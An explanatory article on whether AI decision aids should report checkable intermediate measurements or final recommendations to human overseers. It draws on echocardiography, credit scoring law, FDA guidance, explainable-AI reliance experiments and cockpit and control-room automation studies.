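# Should AI report checkable measurements or final recommendations to its human overseers?

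## What is the difference between a measurement and a recommendation?

An AI system can help a person make a decision by reporting a recommendation or a measurement. A recommendation is a final judgement, such as a diagnosis, a match between two fingerprints, a rating or an action to take. A measurement is an intermediate quantity or description that bears on the decision without making it, such as the outline of an organ on a scan. The overseer is the person who must accept, correct or reject the output. Designers can often build the same technology to report either kind, or both. Researchers in aviation, medicine, forensic science and computing have asked which kind makes it easier for the overseer to notice when the machine is wrong.

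### A heart scan, step by step

Cardiologists judge how well a heart pumps partly by its ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in a chamber that leaves it with each beat. The chamber in question is usually the left ventricle, which pumps blood to the body. A sonographer films it with ultrasound, and software can do much of the rest. The software traces the inner border of the ventricle when it is full and again when it has emptied, in two different views. It then treats the ventricle as a stack of thin discs and adds up their volumes, the same method that the operators follow in *Real-time guiding by deep learning during echocardiography to reduce left ventricular foreshortening*. Suppose it finds 120 ml when full and 72 ml when emptied. Then:

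ejection fraction = (120 − 72) / 120 = 48 / 120 = 40%

The software may stop there. Or it may apply a cut-off of 40%, label the heart's function "reduced", and recommend a treatment.

A person can check every one of these steps, though with different tools and at very different prices. The film comes first. If the ultrasound plane cuts the ventricle at a slant, the picture shows an incomplete cavity, which cardiologists call foreshortening. Both volumes then come out too low, and the ejection fraction with them, according to *Perioperative 3D transoesophageal echocardiography. Part 2*. There is a cheap test for this. The German cardiologists behind *How can common errors in left heart echocardiography be avoided?* advise that the length of the ventricle should not differ by more than 10% between the two views. The outline is cheaper still to check, since a cardiologist can see it lying over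 the picture and redraw it where it leaves the wall. (In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists revised first readings of the ejection fraction that came from software.)

The volumes are harder to check. Calculating them from flat outlines requires assuming that the ventricle is roughly a stretched ellipsoid, which is wrong for a ventricle with a bulge in its wall. *Beyond Simpson's Rule* points out that commercial programs also alter the standard formula in ways that the literature does not describe. A cardiologist may therefore be unable to redo the calculation. Magnetic resonance imaging, the gold standard for these volumes, provides an independent reference, but ultrasound is the first choice because it is cheaper and easier to get.

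Anyone with a calculator can check the fraction, but that confirms only the division. If the software had made both volumes a tenth too small, at 108 and 64.8 ml, the answer would still be 40%. Checking the label "reduced" only requires comparing the fraction with the cut-off. Checking the treatment requires a clinical guideline and facts that no scan contains, such as the patient's symptoms, other illnesses and wishes. *Computer-assisted determination of left ventricular endocardial borders reduces variability* notes that decisions about heart valve surgery and implanted defibrillators rely on these numbers.

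### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a common vocabulary for such chains. It was meant as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. The machine can do more or less of each. When choosing an action, for instance, it may list several options, propose one, act unless the person vetoes it, or act without asking.

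In the heart scan, filming is information gathering, and a program that guides the sonographer's hand towards a better view automates part of it. Tracing the outline and calculating the volumes and ejection fraction are analysis. Recommending a drug means choosing an action. An implanted defibrillator that detects a dangerous rhythm and delivers a shock on its own gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out.

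The label "reduced" is hard to classify. The four-stage model counts a diagnosis as analysis, because it describes the patient and does not pick an action. To the overseer, though, a diagnosis is a final judgement, and so a recommendation. The line between measurement and recommendation therefore falls within the analysis stage. A study that compares "information" automation with "decision" automation may have counted a machine's diagnosis as information.

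### Early is not the same as checkable

How easily a person can check an output is separate from how early it comes in the chain from measurement to recommendation, though people often confuse the two. An output is checkable if the overseer can compare it with evidence that does not depend on the AI, and is willing to spend the time and money this takes.

Consider a program that reports a 12% chance that a patient will need a hospital bed within the year. The number comes early, in that it bears on treatment without naming one. But the patient will either go to hospital or not, and neither outcome shows that 12% was wrong. To test the program, someone has to collect a large number of patients with similar scores and wait a year, and even then the result is a verdict on the program's average performance, which may be no help with this patient. Now consider a chess program that recommends a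 move giving immediate checkmate. This is a recommendation and nothing else, from the last point in the chain at which a person still has a say. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm it from the board in seconds. (If the same program recommends a quiet pawn move because it wins in thirty moves, hardly anyone can.)

The definition requires a check that is both independent of the program and practical to carry out. A program's own statement that it is 95% confident is not independent. Magnetic resonance imaging is independent, but it is too expensive for most patients. How practical a check is also depends on who does it and when. Unlike a patient, a cardiologist can judge an outline at a glance, but a cardiologist with forty scans to sign before lunch may be little better off than the patient. So reporting an output from earlier in the chain helps people catch errors only if somebody can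 and will check that output.

### Three ways to build the same tool

A designer could have heart-scan software show only the outline, the two volumes and the 40%. The doctor would then decide what 40% means for this patient.

Alternatively, the software could show all of that and use a stated rule to compute the label "reduced" from the displayed numbers. Concept bottleneck models work the same way: they first predict named, human-readable features, then compute their final prediction from those features alone.

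Or the designer could train an end-to-end system, a network that goes straight from the film to "reduced" with no intermediate step that a person sees. A second procedure can then supply a reason, such as a coloured patch over the part of the picture that most affected the result, or a sentence about a weakly contracting wall.

A verdict computed from measurements can look the same on the screen as a verdict with an explanation added afterwards. The doctor can tell them apart by correcting what is shown and seeing whether the verdict changes. If the doctor redraws the second outline so that 72 ml becomes 60 ml, the ejection fraction rises to 50%, and a label computed from it has to change. If the explanation was added afterwards, the doctor can reject all of it and the label stays the same. The explanation may still be a fair description of what the network did, but a doctor who finds it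 convincing has checked only the explanation, and the verdict could still be wrong.

A program can likewise display a measurement that it doesn't use to reach its conclusion. *Revolutionizing Cardiology* describes EchoNet-Dynamic, an AI system that outlines the left ventricle and estimates the ejection fraction. A program can do both without deriving the estimate from the outline, and if it does, even a perfect outline is weak evidence that the estimate is correct.

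### How overseers go wrong

Suppose the emptied ventricle really holds 60 ml, so the heart ejects a healthier 50%, but the software has drawn its outline too wide and reports 72 ml and 40%. A doctor who accepts the 40% shows over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong. If the doctor then prescribes a drug the patient does not need, that is a commission error, a wrong action taken because an automated aid wrongly advised it. Under-reliance means rejecting AI output when it is right, as when the software correctly reports 40% but the doctor dismisses it because the heart "looks fine".

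Automation bias, which lies behind much over-reliance, is the habit of following automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a similar definition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), but adds errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no prompt came. The FDA also says the bias grows in emergencies, when people have too little time to consider anything else.

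You can't measure over-reliance or under-reliance by how often people agree with a system, because people should agree when its output is correct. A study has to count both, since a designer can nearly eliminate over-reliance by making everyone distrust the machine, but this causes a lot of under-reliance. Reporting a measurement doesn't prevent over-reliance by itself, because a doctor can accept "72 ml" just as passively as "reduced".

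### A number that works as a verdict

Some outputs look like measurements but function as recommendations. Credit scores are the best-documented case. SCHUFA, a private German company, says it holds data on about 68 million people. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, notes that this is nearly every adult in the country. SCHUFA supplies banks, phone companies and shops with a score that predicts whether a person will pay, based on the past behaviour of similar people, but does not include a recommended action.

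A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions.

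The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not accept this. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that significantly affects them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court held that producing the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The Court also saw a gap in protection if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ, because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not explain it, because it generally does not have the information.

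On this reasoning, whether an output is a measurement or a recommendation depends on how its recipients use it, not on its form. An ejection fraction would also function as a recommendation in a hospital that implanted a defibrillator in everyone below 40% and in nobody above. The doctors there could at least look at the outline, while OQ's lender had nothing similar to check.

SCHUFA has since introduced a score that people can calculate themselves. According to SCHUFA, it runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. The old method used about 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. A person with no payment problems on file gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a debt gets 100, rising to 152 after two years, and SCHUFA calculates no score for anyone with an unsettled debt. People can also compare many of the inputs with their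 own papers, but they would need a large set of repayment histories to check whether a clean record should earn 264 points.

The complaints that vzbv gathered between March and May 2026 suggest how far this goes. One man with over 300,000 euros at hand and no debts could not see why he scored 695. Another wanted to correct the age of his home address, and SCHUFA would do it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. These are hand-picked cases, so they cannot show how common such trouble is. The address is still a neat instance of an input that a person can check in principle and may not bother to, because of the price. Many lenders, besides, had yet to change over. SCHUFA put the share of its industry-score customers using the new score at around 25%, and expected about 50% by the end of 2026, in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*

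The CJEU looked at how lenders use a number, whereas the FDA asks whether a clinician could check the basis for one. A 2016 US law exempts decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results, and it must support the professional's judgement without directing it. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

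In its current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, the FDA says that under that last condition developers should identify the inputs, describe the method and the data behind it in plain language, report how well the software did in validation studies, and show what is missing or unusual in the individual patient's record. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that lists treatment options for advanced kidney disease passes because it shows how the patient's data match the criteria in a named guideline and flags missing inputs. Another program, which learned from 100,000 cases at ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, fails because it does not adequately disclose what it takes from the record or which variables drove its suggestions. Both programs produce recommendations, but only the first gives the doctor enough information to check the basis for them.

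How much time the clinician has also matters. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts trouble in the next 24 hours, the rules apply, because the FDA thinks a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the prediction. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 revision moved most of this concern about urgency into the independent-review condition. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the agency now more openly permits software that offers a single recommendation. Together, the changes put less weight on how many options the software offers and more on whether the clinician can question them.

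The independent-review test doesn't apply to the heart-scan software, because any program that makes measurements on a medical image counts as a device, however openly it displays them. But the FDA will probably not regulate a program that reads a radiologist's written findings and drafts a report with a specific diagnosis for the doctor to revise. Software that measures may therefore face a heavier legal burden than software that suggests a diagnosis.

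A larger limitation is that the FDA's test concerns only whether a clinician could review the basis of a recommendation, and a clinician who could may still not do so. The FDA asks for little on this point, stating in its guidance that in some cases developers "may need to perform usability testing".

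## Why might a measurement be easier to check than a verdict?

People who favour reporting measurements expect overseers to check a measurement where they would have accepted a verdict unchecked. Their argument has four premises: a measurement answers a narrower question than a verdict, the overseer can compare it with something other than the AI, the overseer can see where it is wrong, and it does not include a recommendation. All four hold for the outline in a heart scan, so that example rather favours their argument.

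### Testing the premises

Cardiologists know what a heart wall looks like, so they can answer "is this the wall of the ventricle?" without knowing about the patient's other illnesses. "Does this patient need a defibrillator?" is a larger question, which also depends on those illnesses. But a narrower question isn't always easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) discuss an earlier experiment in which people judged photographs of food and the AI listed the ingredients. They point out that guessing the calories in each ingredient and adding them up is about as much work as guessing the total. Few people know the calories in a spoonful of dressing, and splitting a verdict into parts only helps if the overseer knows the parts better than the whole.

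The outline can also be checked against the picture underneath it. Some final answers have an equally good reference. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. That sentence is enough to confirm the answer. Highlighting helps much less when an AI calls a film review positive and marks the opening praise for the special effects, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A reference can also have the same fault as the AI's output, as when an outline perfectly fits a foreshortened picture and both are wrong.

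A measurement also makes an error easier to locate. A doctor who sees the line stray from the wall can redraw that stretch and keep the rest, while one who distrusts the label "reduced" has to start again from the film. But the person still has to correct the error after finding it. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into a thousand classes and are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. Both accept its correct answers and do the rest themselves. Avery then scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, a gain of two percentage points from a perfect check, and Blake scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

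The last premise comes from psychology: Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option and neglect the others. In principle, a measurement leaves them to form their own view. But this gives people little protection once an institution has adopted a cut-off, as with the lenders who refused nearly everyone with a low SCHUFA score.

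### When is a check worth its cost?

Even a check that would work has to compete with everything else the overseer could be doing. A simple model captures this. Let p be the chance that the AI's output is wrong, L the loss if nobody notices, d the chance that checking finds the error, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. A sensible overseer checks only if

p × L × d > c

Suppose the AI's report has the same probability of being wrong, p = 0.05, whether it is a verdict or a measurement, and an uncaught error causes a loss of L = 100. (All the figures here are illustrative.) Let d be the probability that a check catches an error, and c the effort of checking, in the same units as L. A verdict is hard to check, so say that d = 0.3 and c = 10. Checking then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 100 × 0.3 = 1.5, which is less than the effort of 10, so the overseer should not check.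 For a measurement with d = 0.9 and c = 2, checking prevents an average loss of 4.5, which is more than the effort of 2, so the overseer should check.

The advantage disappears quickly as the number of measurements grows. If the AI reports ten measurements and the overseer must check all of them to find the one error, the cost is 20 and the saving is still 4.5. Checking is worth its cost for at most two measurements. The loss from a missed error would have to exceed about 444 before all ten were worth checking. Replacing one verdict with many measurements may therefore make the whole report harder to check, even if each item is easier.

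The model also implies that when a system is good enough for p to fall below about 2.2%, even the single easy-to-check measurement is no longer worth checking, so the remaining errors go unexamined. This can be reasonable. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and argue that the person should defer to the AI even though it will occasionally be wrong. But the formula doesn't account for who bears the loss L. A doctor with forty scans to sign has to spend the time checking, while the patient bears most of the loss from a missed error, so a doctor who considers only their own time and losses will check too little.

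### Do people behave this way?

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar theory, that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of relying on the AI. In five studies with 731 participants in total, they asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the route ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

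The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The researchers think this is because people can solve a small maze by eye, so the route saves them little effort, whereas checking an answer to a large maze without the route means solving the whole maze. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, left, up" and so on), people over-relied on it more than with the highlighted route, and about as much as with no route. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In a small exploratory test, the highlighted route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

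These results fit the model well. Written directions raise c, the blue line lowers it, and the bonus raises L. But the researchers also designed the task so that every error was visible to anyone who followed the line to its end. Few real measurements guarantee that a check will reveal any error. The studies are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but weak evidence about how often AI developers can reduce that effort.

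Fok and Weld go further. They claim that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that for a single decision it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning. They sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the pair also did better than either alone when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

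That split is suspiciously clean, since Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves when the results were already public, and five is a small number. They also class written explanations of logic questions as impossible to verify, but a newer experiment casts doubt on this. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer still found the correct one 27.5% of the time, compared with 35.0% for people who also saw its probability for each option and 47.5% for people who read an explanation by ChatGPT-5. The last group got 72.5% of all questions right, well above the AI's own score.

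The order was reversed on visual puzzles. People recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors with probabilities and from 16.2% with written explanations, though with 20 people in each group the differences were not statistically significant. This may be because readers can check each step of a logical argument against the text of the question, but can't do this so easily with a description of a pattern of shapes. If so, whether an output is verifiable depends on the task and the reader as much as on whether the output is a measurement or an explanation. Results in the wider literature are also mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of them on novices, that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. The researchers' interventions helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

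### The case against: people combine evidence badly

Even if overseers catch more errors in measurements, somebody still has to turn the corrected measurements into a decision, and studies have long found that people often do this worse than simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing the two, when there were about twenty studies on questions such as which prisoners would break parole and which students would get good grades. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. Grove later collected 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were more accurate in eight. In most of the studies, the experts had all the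 formula's information and more.

In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It added up 30 ratings taken from each patient's history and psychiatric examination, many of them based on impressions. Of the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale had correctly predicted 90% and the psychiatric staff 52%. The scale's inputs came from human judgement, so the staff's disadvantage lay in combining such facts into a prediction.

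Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, draw the same distinction between collecting information, which people do well, and combining it, which they do less well. In their analysis of hiring, predictions of job performance correlated at .44 with actual performance when a formula combined the data and at .28 when experts did. For academic outcomes other than grades, such as finishing a degree, the correlations were nearly equal, at .47 and .46. Much of the experts' difficulty is that they weigh information inconsistently. An expert gives past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next, which usually makes the prediction worse. A formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements tends to outperform the expert.

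This is a serious problem for the measurement design, because it gives the machine the job that people do fairly well and leaves people with the job they do badly. Another illustrative example shows how much that can cost. Assume that the AI is right 90% of the time whether it reports a verdict or measurements, and ignore false alarms, where an overseer "corrects" something that was right. Overseers catch and fix 20% of wrong verdicts, but 60% of wrong measurements:

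verdicts: 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 92%

measurements: 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 96%

So far measurements are ahead. But if the overseers combine correct measurements into the correct decision only 95% of the time, the final figure is 0.95 × 96% = 91.2%, which is slightly worse than reporting the verdict. They would have to combine them correctly about 95.8% of the time to break even. If false alarms also led the overseers to spoil one correct measurement in fifty, the 96% would fall to 94.2% and the final figure to about 89.5%.

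The studies in Meehl's evidence compared how well people and formulas make predictions from a given set of facts. They did not test who would notice that one of the facts was false, and a formula given an ejection fraction of 40% will use it even if the true value is 50%. The two findings are therefore compatible, and they suggest having a person correct the measurements and a fixed rule combine them. The heart-scan program that recalculates its label when a doctor redraws the outline works this way. In the example, such a system would keep the whole 96%, provided the rule is right. The objection is strongest where no tested rule exists and the overseer has to weigh everything unaided.

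### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposes a different way to keep people involved, an "evaluative AI" that doesn't have to recommend anything. The person suggests a hypothesis, and the system gives the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative they want to consider. Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible conditions to three. If the doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin cancer images. The hope is that people will test their own ideas, as good diagnosticians do, instead of deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

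Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence as well. The approach probably takes more mental effort, so Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where there is time to explore. Fok and Weld group it with techniques that force people to think harder, which can improve accuracy but take time and try their patience. They suggest it would work better if the evidence were easy to verify.

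Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, such as its age, the system calculated a weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | any other hypothesis) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is a likelihood ratio. If good construction is four times as probable in a high-priced house as in other houses, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so the feature counts in favour of "high". A negative weight counts against it. One group saw the AI's prediction and the weights behind it, and another saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction.

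People who saw the evidence without a prediction agreed with the AI's wrong answers 53.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for those who saw the prediction. They also rejected its right answers more often (24.4% against 17.8%). Their judgements were somewhat better overall and took no longer. But the researchers had chosen the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, and reducing over-reliance helps most when the AI is often wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the extra rejections would lose about 5.9 correct answers in every hundred, and the extra caution would gain at most 2.1. The losses would start to exceed the gains at an accuracy of roughly 76%. People would probably behave differently with a better AI, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that we can't assume a result from an unreliable system holds for a reliable one.

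For one house, the evidence all favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high". Everyone who saw it chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". A weight of evidence is a measurement, but these participants could not check it. They could see how old the house was, but, as with the points in SCHUFA's new score, they had no way of checking how much its age ought to count. Withholding the recommendation does not always help either. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians on simulated emergencies and found a significant gain over no AI only when a recommendation accompanied the information.

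### The quantity that nobody measured

The checks described so far all start from something on the screen, so they can miss errors of omission. Suppose a program reports an ejection fraction of 60%, and the cardiologist confirms the outlines, the volumes and the division. If the patient has a leaking mitral valve, some of the blood leaving the ventricle flows backwards into the chamber it came from, and less reaches the body than the 60% suggests. The program hasn't reported how much blood leaks back, and the cardiologist can't find that out by checking the outlines more carefully.

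Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze that has three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. The AI names an exit and draws a path to it. Anyone can confirm that the path is valid, but that is almost no help in judging whether another exit is closer. They predict that people would do well if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit, though they did not test this. Even then, the comparison depends on each path really being the shortest to its exit, which people can't establish just by checking that no path crosses a wall.

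In the cost model, d is zero for such an error, however easy the check is. If a third of the AI's errors were of this kind, the measurement's d would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and the saving from 4.5 to 3. That still exceeds the cost of 2, so the overseer should keep checking, but should not conclude from a clean check that the decision is safe. This may be difficult, because supporting material can make people more confident without making them more accurate. When Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people an AI's answer to visual puzzles and then an explanation, accuracy barely changed, from 49.8% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

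A verdict can hide a missing quantity just as easily. An end-to-end system might even have detected signs of the leaking valve that a program limited to outlines would ignore, in which case its verdict would be right and the list of measurements misleading. A designer can, however, fix the list of required quantities in advance, so that the cardiologist will notice if the line for "backward flow through the valve" is blank. This works only for quantities that somebody thought to include, and it is harder to arrange for a general agent, an AI system that carries out open-ended tasks and often decides what to put in its report.

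## What did experiments in cockpits and control rooms find?

The oldest direct comparisons of the two designs come from aviation and process control. Engineers designing warning systems had to choose between status displays, which only describe a problem, and command displays, which recommend a response.

### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice changes how an aircraft flies and can make the wing or tail stall, meaning it suddenly loses much of its lift. Pilots may notice the ice late. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that 93% of the 386 airline pilots who answered a survey detected ice mainly by looking for it, though a pilot can't always see the tail. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail require different responses, so the pilot has to work out where the ice is before reacting.

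The team put 27 commercial pilots in a moving simulator for 20 landing approaches each. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display that also gave commands. There was ice on the wing in eight approaches, on the tail in eight, and none in four. The aid's information was right only 70% of the time, but the simulator also shook the airframe or the controls as real icing does, so the pilots had some evidence independent of the aid.

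Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information, and 89% with wrong information. These figures combine the two displays, so they show the harm from wrong information but not how much the commands added. Wrong information did more harm, however, when it came with commands or when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute most of the harm to pilots following the aid even though the shaking contradicted it.

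By a rough calculation, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in about 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39% of cases, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well as they would without it. This assumes that pilots would treat a better aid the same way. They might well trust it more, which would make its remaining errors more dangerous.

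Bragg and colleagues suggest that commands may be better when a pilot has to react immediately, even at the risk of a wrong action, and that a status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. That advice is hard to apply to a stall close to the ground, where the pilot has little time and a mistake may be fatal.

The status display's "ice on the tail" is a diagnosis rather than a measurement, so both groups with an aid received a final judgement from the machine. The same research project was working on something closer to a measurement, an estimate of how much extra lift an aircraft gained for each degree that it tilted up into the airflow. It made these estimates during test flights of a NASA Twin Otter, a small propeller aircraft, in early 2001. The figure fell as ice built up and returned to about its normal value once the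 de-icing equipment had cleared the ice. The simulator experiment did not display this estimate, so it did not test whether pilots would check it against the way the aircraft was handling.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in a 2007 experiment on military command-and-control decisions, which Manzey and colleagues summarise. They compared an aid that gave only information with three that supported the decision itself to different degrees. All four aids helped when they were accurate. Wrong advice made people's decisions less accurate than with no aid, and the loss was greatest when the aid named a single best decision.

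### A wrong diagnosis in a space capsule

Manzey and colleagues' own experiment gave a different result. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, such as a valve leaking or sticking open, the students had to identify it and order the right repair. They could click to see tank levels, valve flows and history graphs for ten seconds each. For most faults, two to four of these readings were enough to identify the cause or test a diagnosis.

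Fourteen students worked unaided. The other 42 had a program that diagnosed faults, in three versions that did progressively more of the work. The experimenters warned these students that the program could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses. Over two hours, the program diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one.

| What the program did | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
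|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Also recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50.0%) |
| Also carried out the actions, once the student agreed | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

The differences between these groups are not statistically significant. With 14 people in each group, one student changes a group's rate by seven percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. But there is no sign that over-reliance grew steadily as the program did more.

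All three versions supplied a diagnosis, however, so this experiment also compared verdicts with verdicts plus something else. Only the unaided students worked from readings alone, and 13 of those 14 correctly identified the fault that the program misdiagnosed. But the unaided students got only about 91% of all the faults right. The aided students got nearly all of the 18 correctly diagnosed faults right, and they averaged about 98% even when the misdiagnosed fault, which misled 18 of them, was included. The readings also came from the capsule's sensors, so the experiment did not test what happens when an AI gets a measurement wrong.

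According to records of their clicks, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the program, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

To find out why, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the version that carried out the actions. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about the readings. Eleven students missed the error. Six of them had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, but only one could correctly report what they showed. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the program's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. The researchers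 call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

The model in the previous section assumes a fixed probability d that a check finds an error. These students checked and still missed the error. Their mistaken memories suggest that a diagnosis on the screen may lower d for the readings beside it, because people see what the diagnosis has led them to expect. If so, a program that reports both measurements and a recommendation might lose some of the benefit of the measurements. Five people are too few to establish this, and the experiment didn't include a group that saw the readings before the diagnosis.

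In other respects, the students behaved as the model predicts. In the first experiment, they made 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but only 91.1% for the most complicated faults, where they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. For these faults, the students whose program carried out the repairs tended to look at the readings but skip the interventions.

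Seeing the program fail early made students more careful. In the second experiment, half of the students saw it make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed its later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The students who saw the early failure trusted the program again after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything. An operator in a real control room might go months without seeing a failure, and an experiment lasting a few hours can't show whether the habit of checking would last that long.

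More automation can even lead to more checking. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same task, Lorenz and colleagues gave some people a program that would act on its own unless they vetoed it. Manzey and colleagues report that these people spent longer cross-checking the diagnosis than people whose program only recommended actions. But the program waited a fixed time for a veto, so the pause, rather than the automation, may have caused the extra checking.

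### Eighteen experiments in one calculation

The individual experiments were small and their results disagreed, so researchers pooled them. This work led to the theory of the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to the theory, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes performance worse when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the theory in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation).

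Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions by how much the machine did, with unaided work lowest. A version ranked higher if the machine did more of the same kind of work or took on a later stage, for example by recommending a repair as well as diagnosing the fault. They then ranked the same versions by how well people performed, treating two versions as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount.

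The next step was to calculate how well the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It is +1 if performance always improves with more automation, and −1 if it always gets worse. The calculation compares every possible pair of versions. A pair agrees if the version with more automation also had the better performance, and disagrees if it had the worse:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

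Manzey's first capsule experiment was one of the 18, and it makes a convenient example. At the end, all the students had to manage without the program. Those who had received only a diagnosis, or a diagnosis and recommended actions, kept the oxygen level within its limits better than they had at the start. Those whose program had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. The three versions make three pairs. The two versions that left the actions to the student are tied, and in the other two pairs the version with more automation had the worse result:

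tau = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82

Finally, the researchers averaged the correlations from experiments that had measured the same thing. The degree of automation had an average correlation of +.51 with routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −.34 with performance after the automation had broken down, across nine. The researchers then looked separately at six experiments in which the higher degree of automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the correlations were +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that automation is most likely to do harm when it goes from analysing to choosing.

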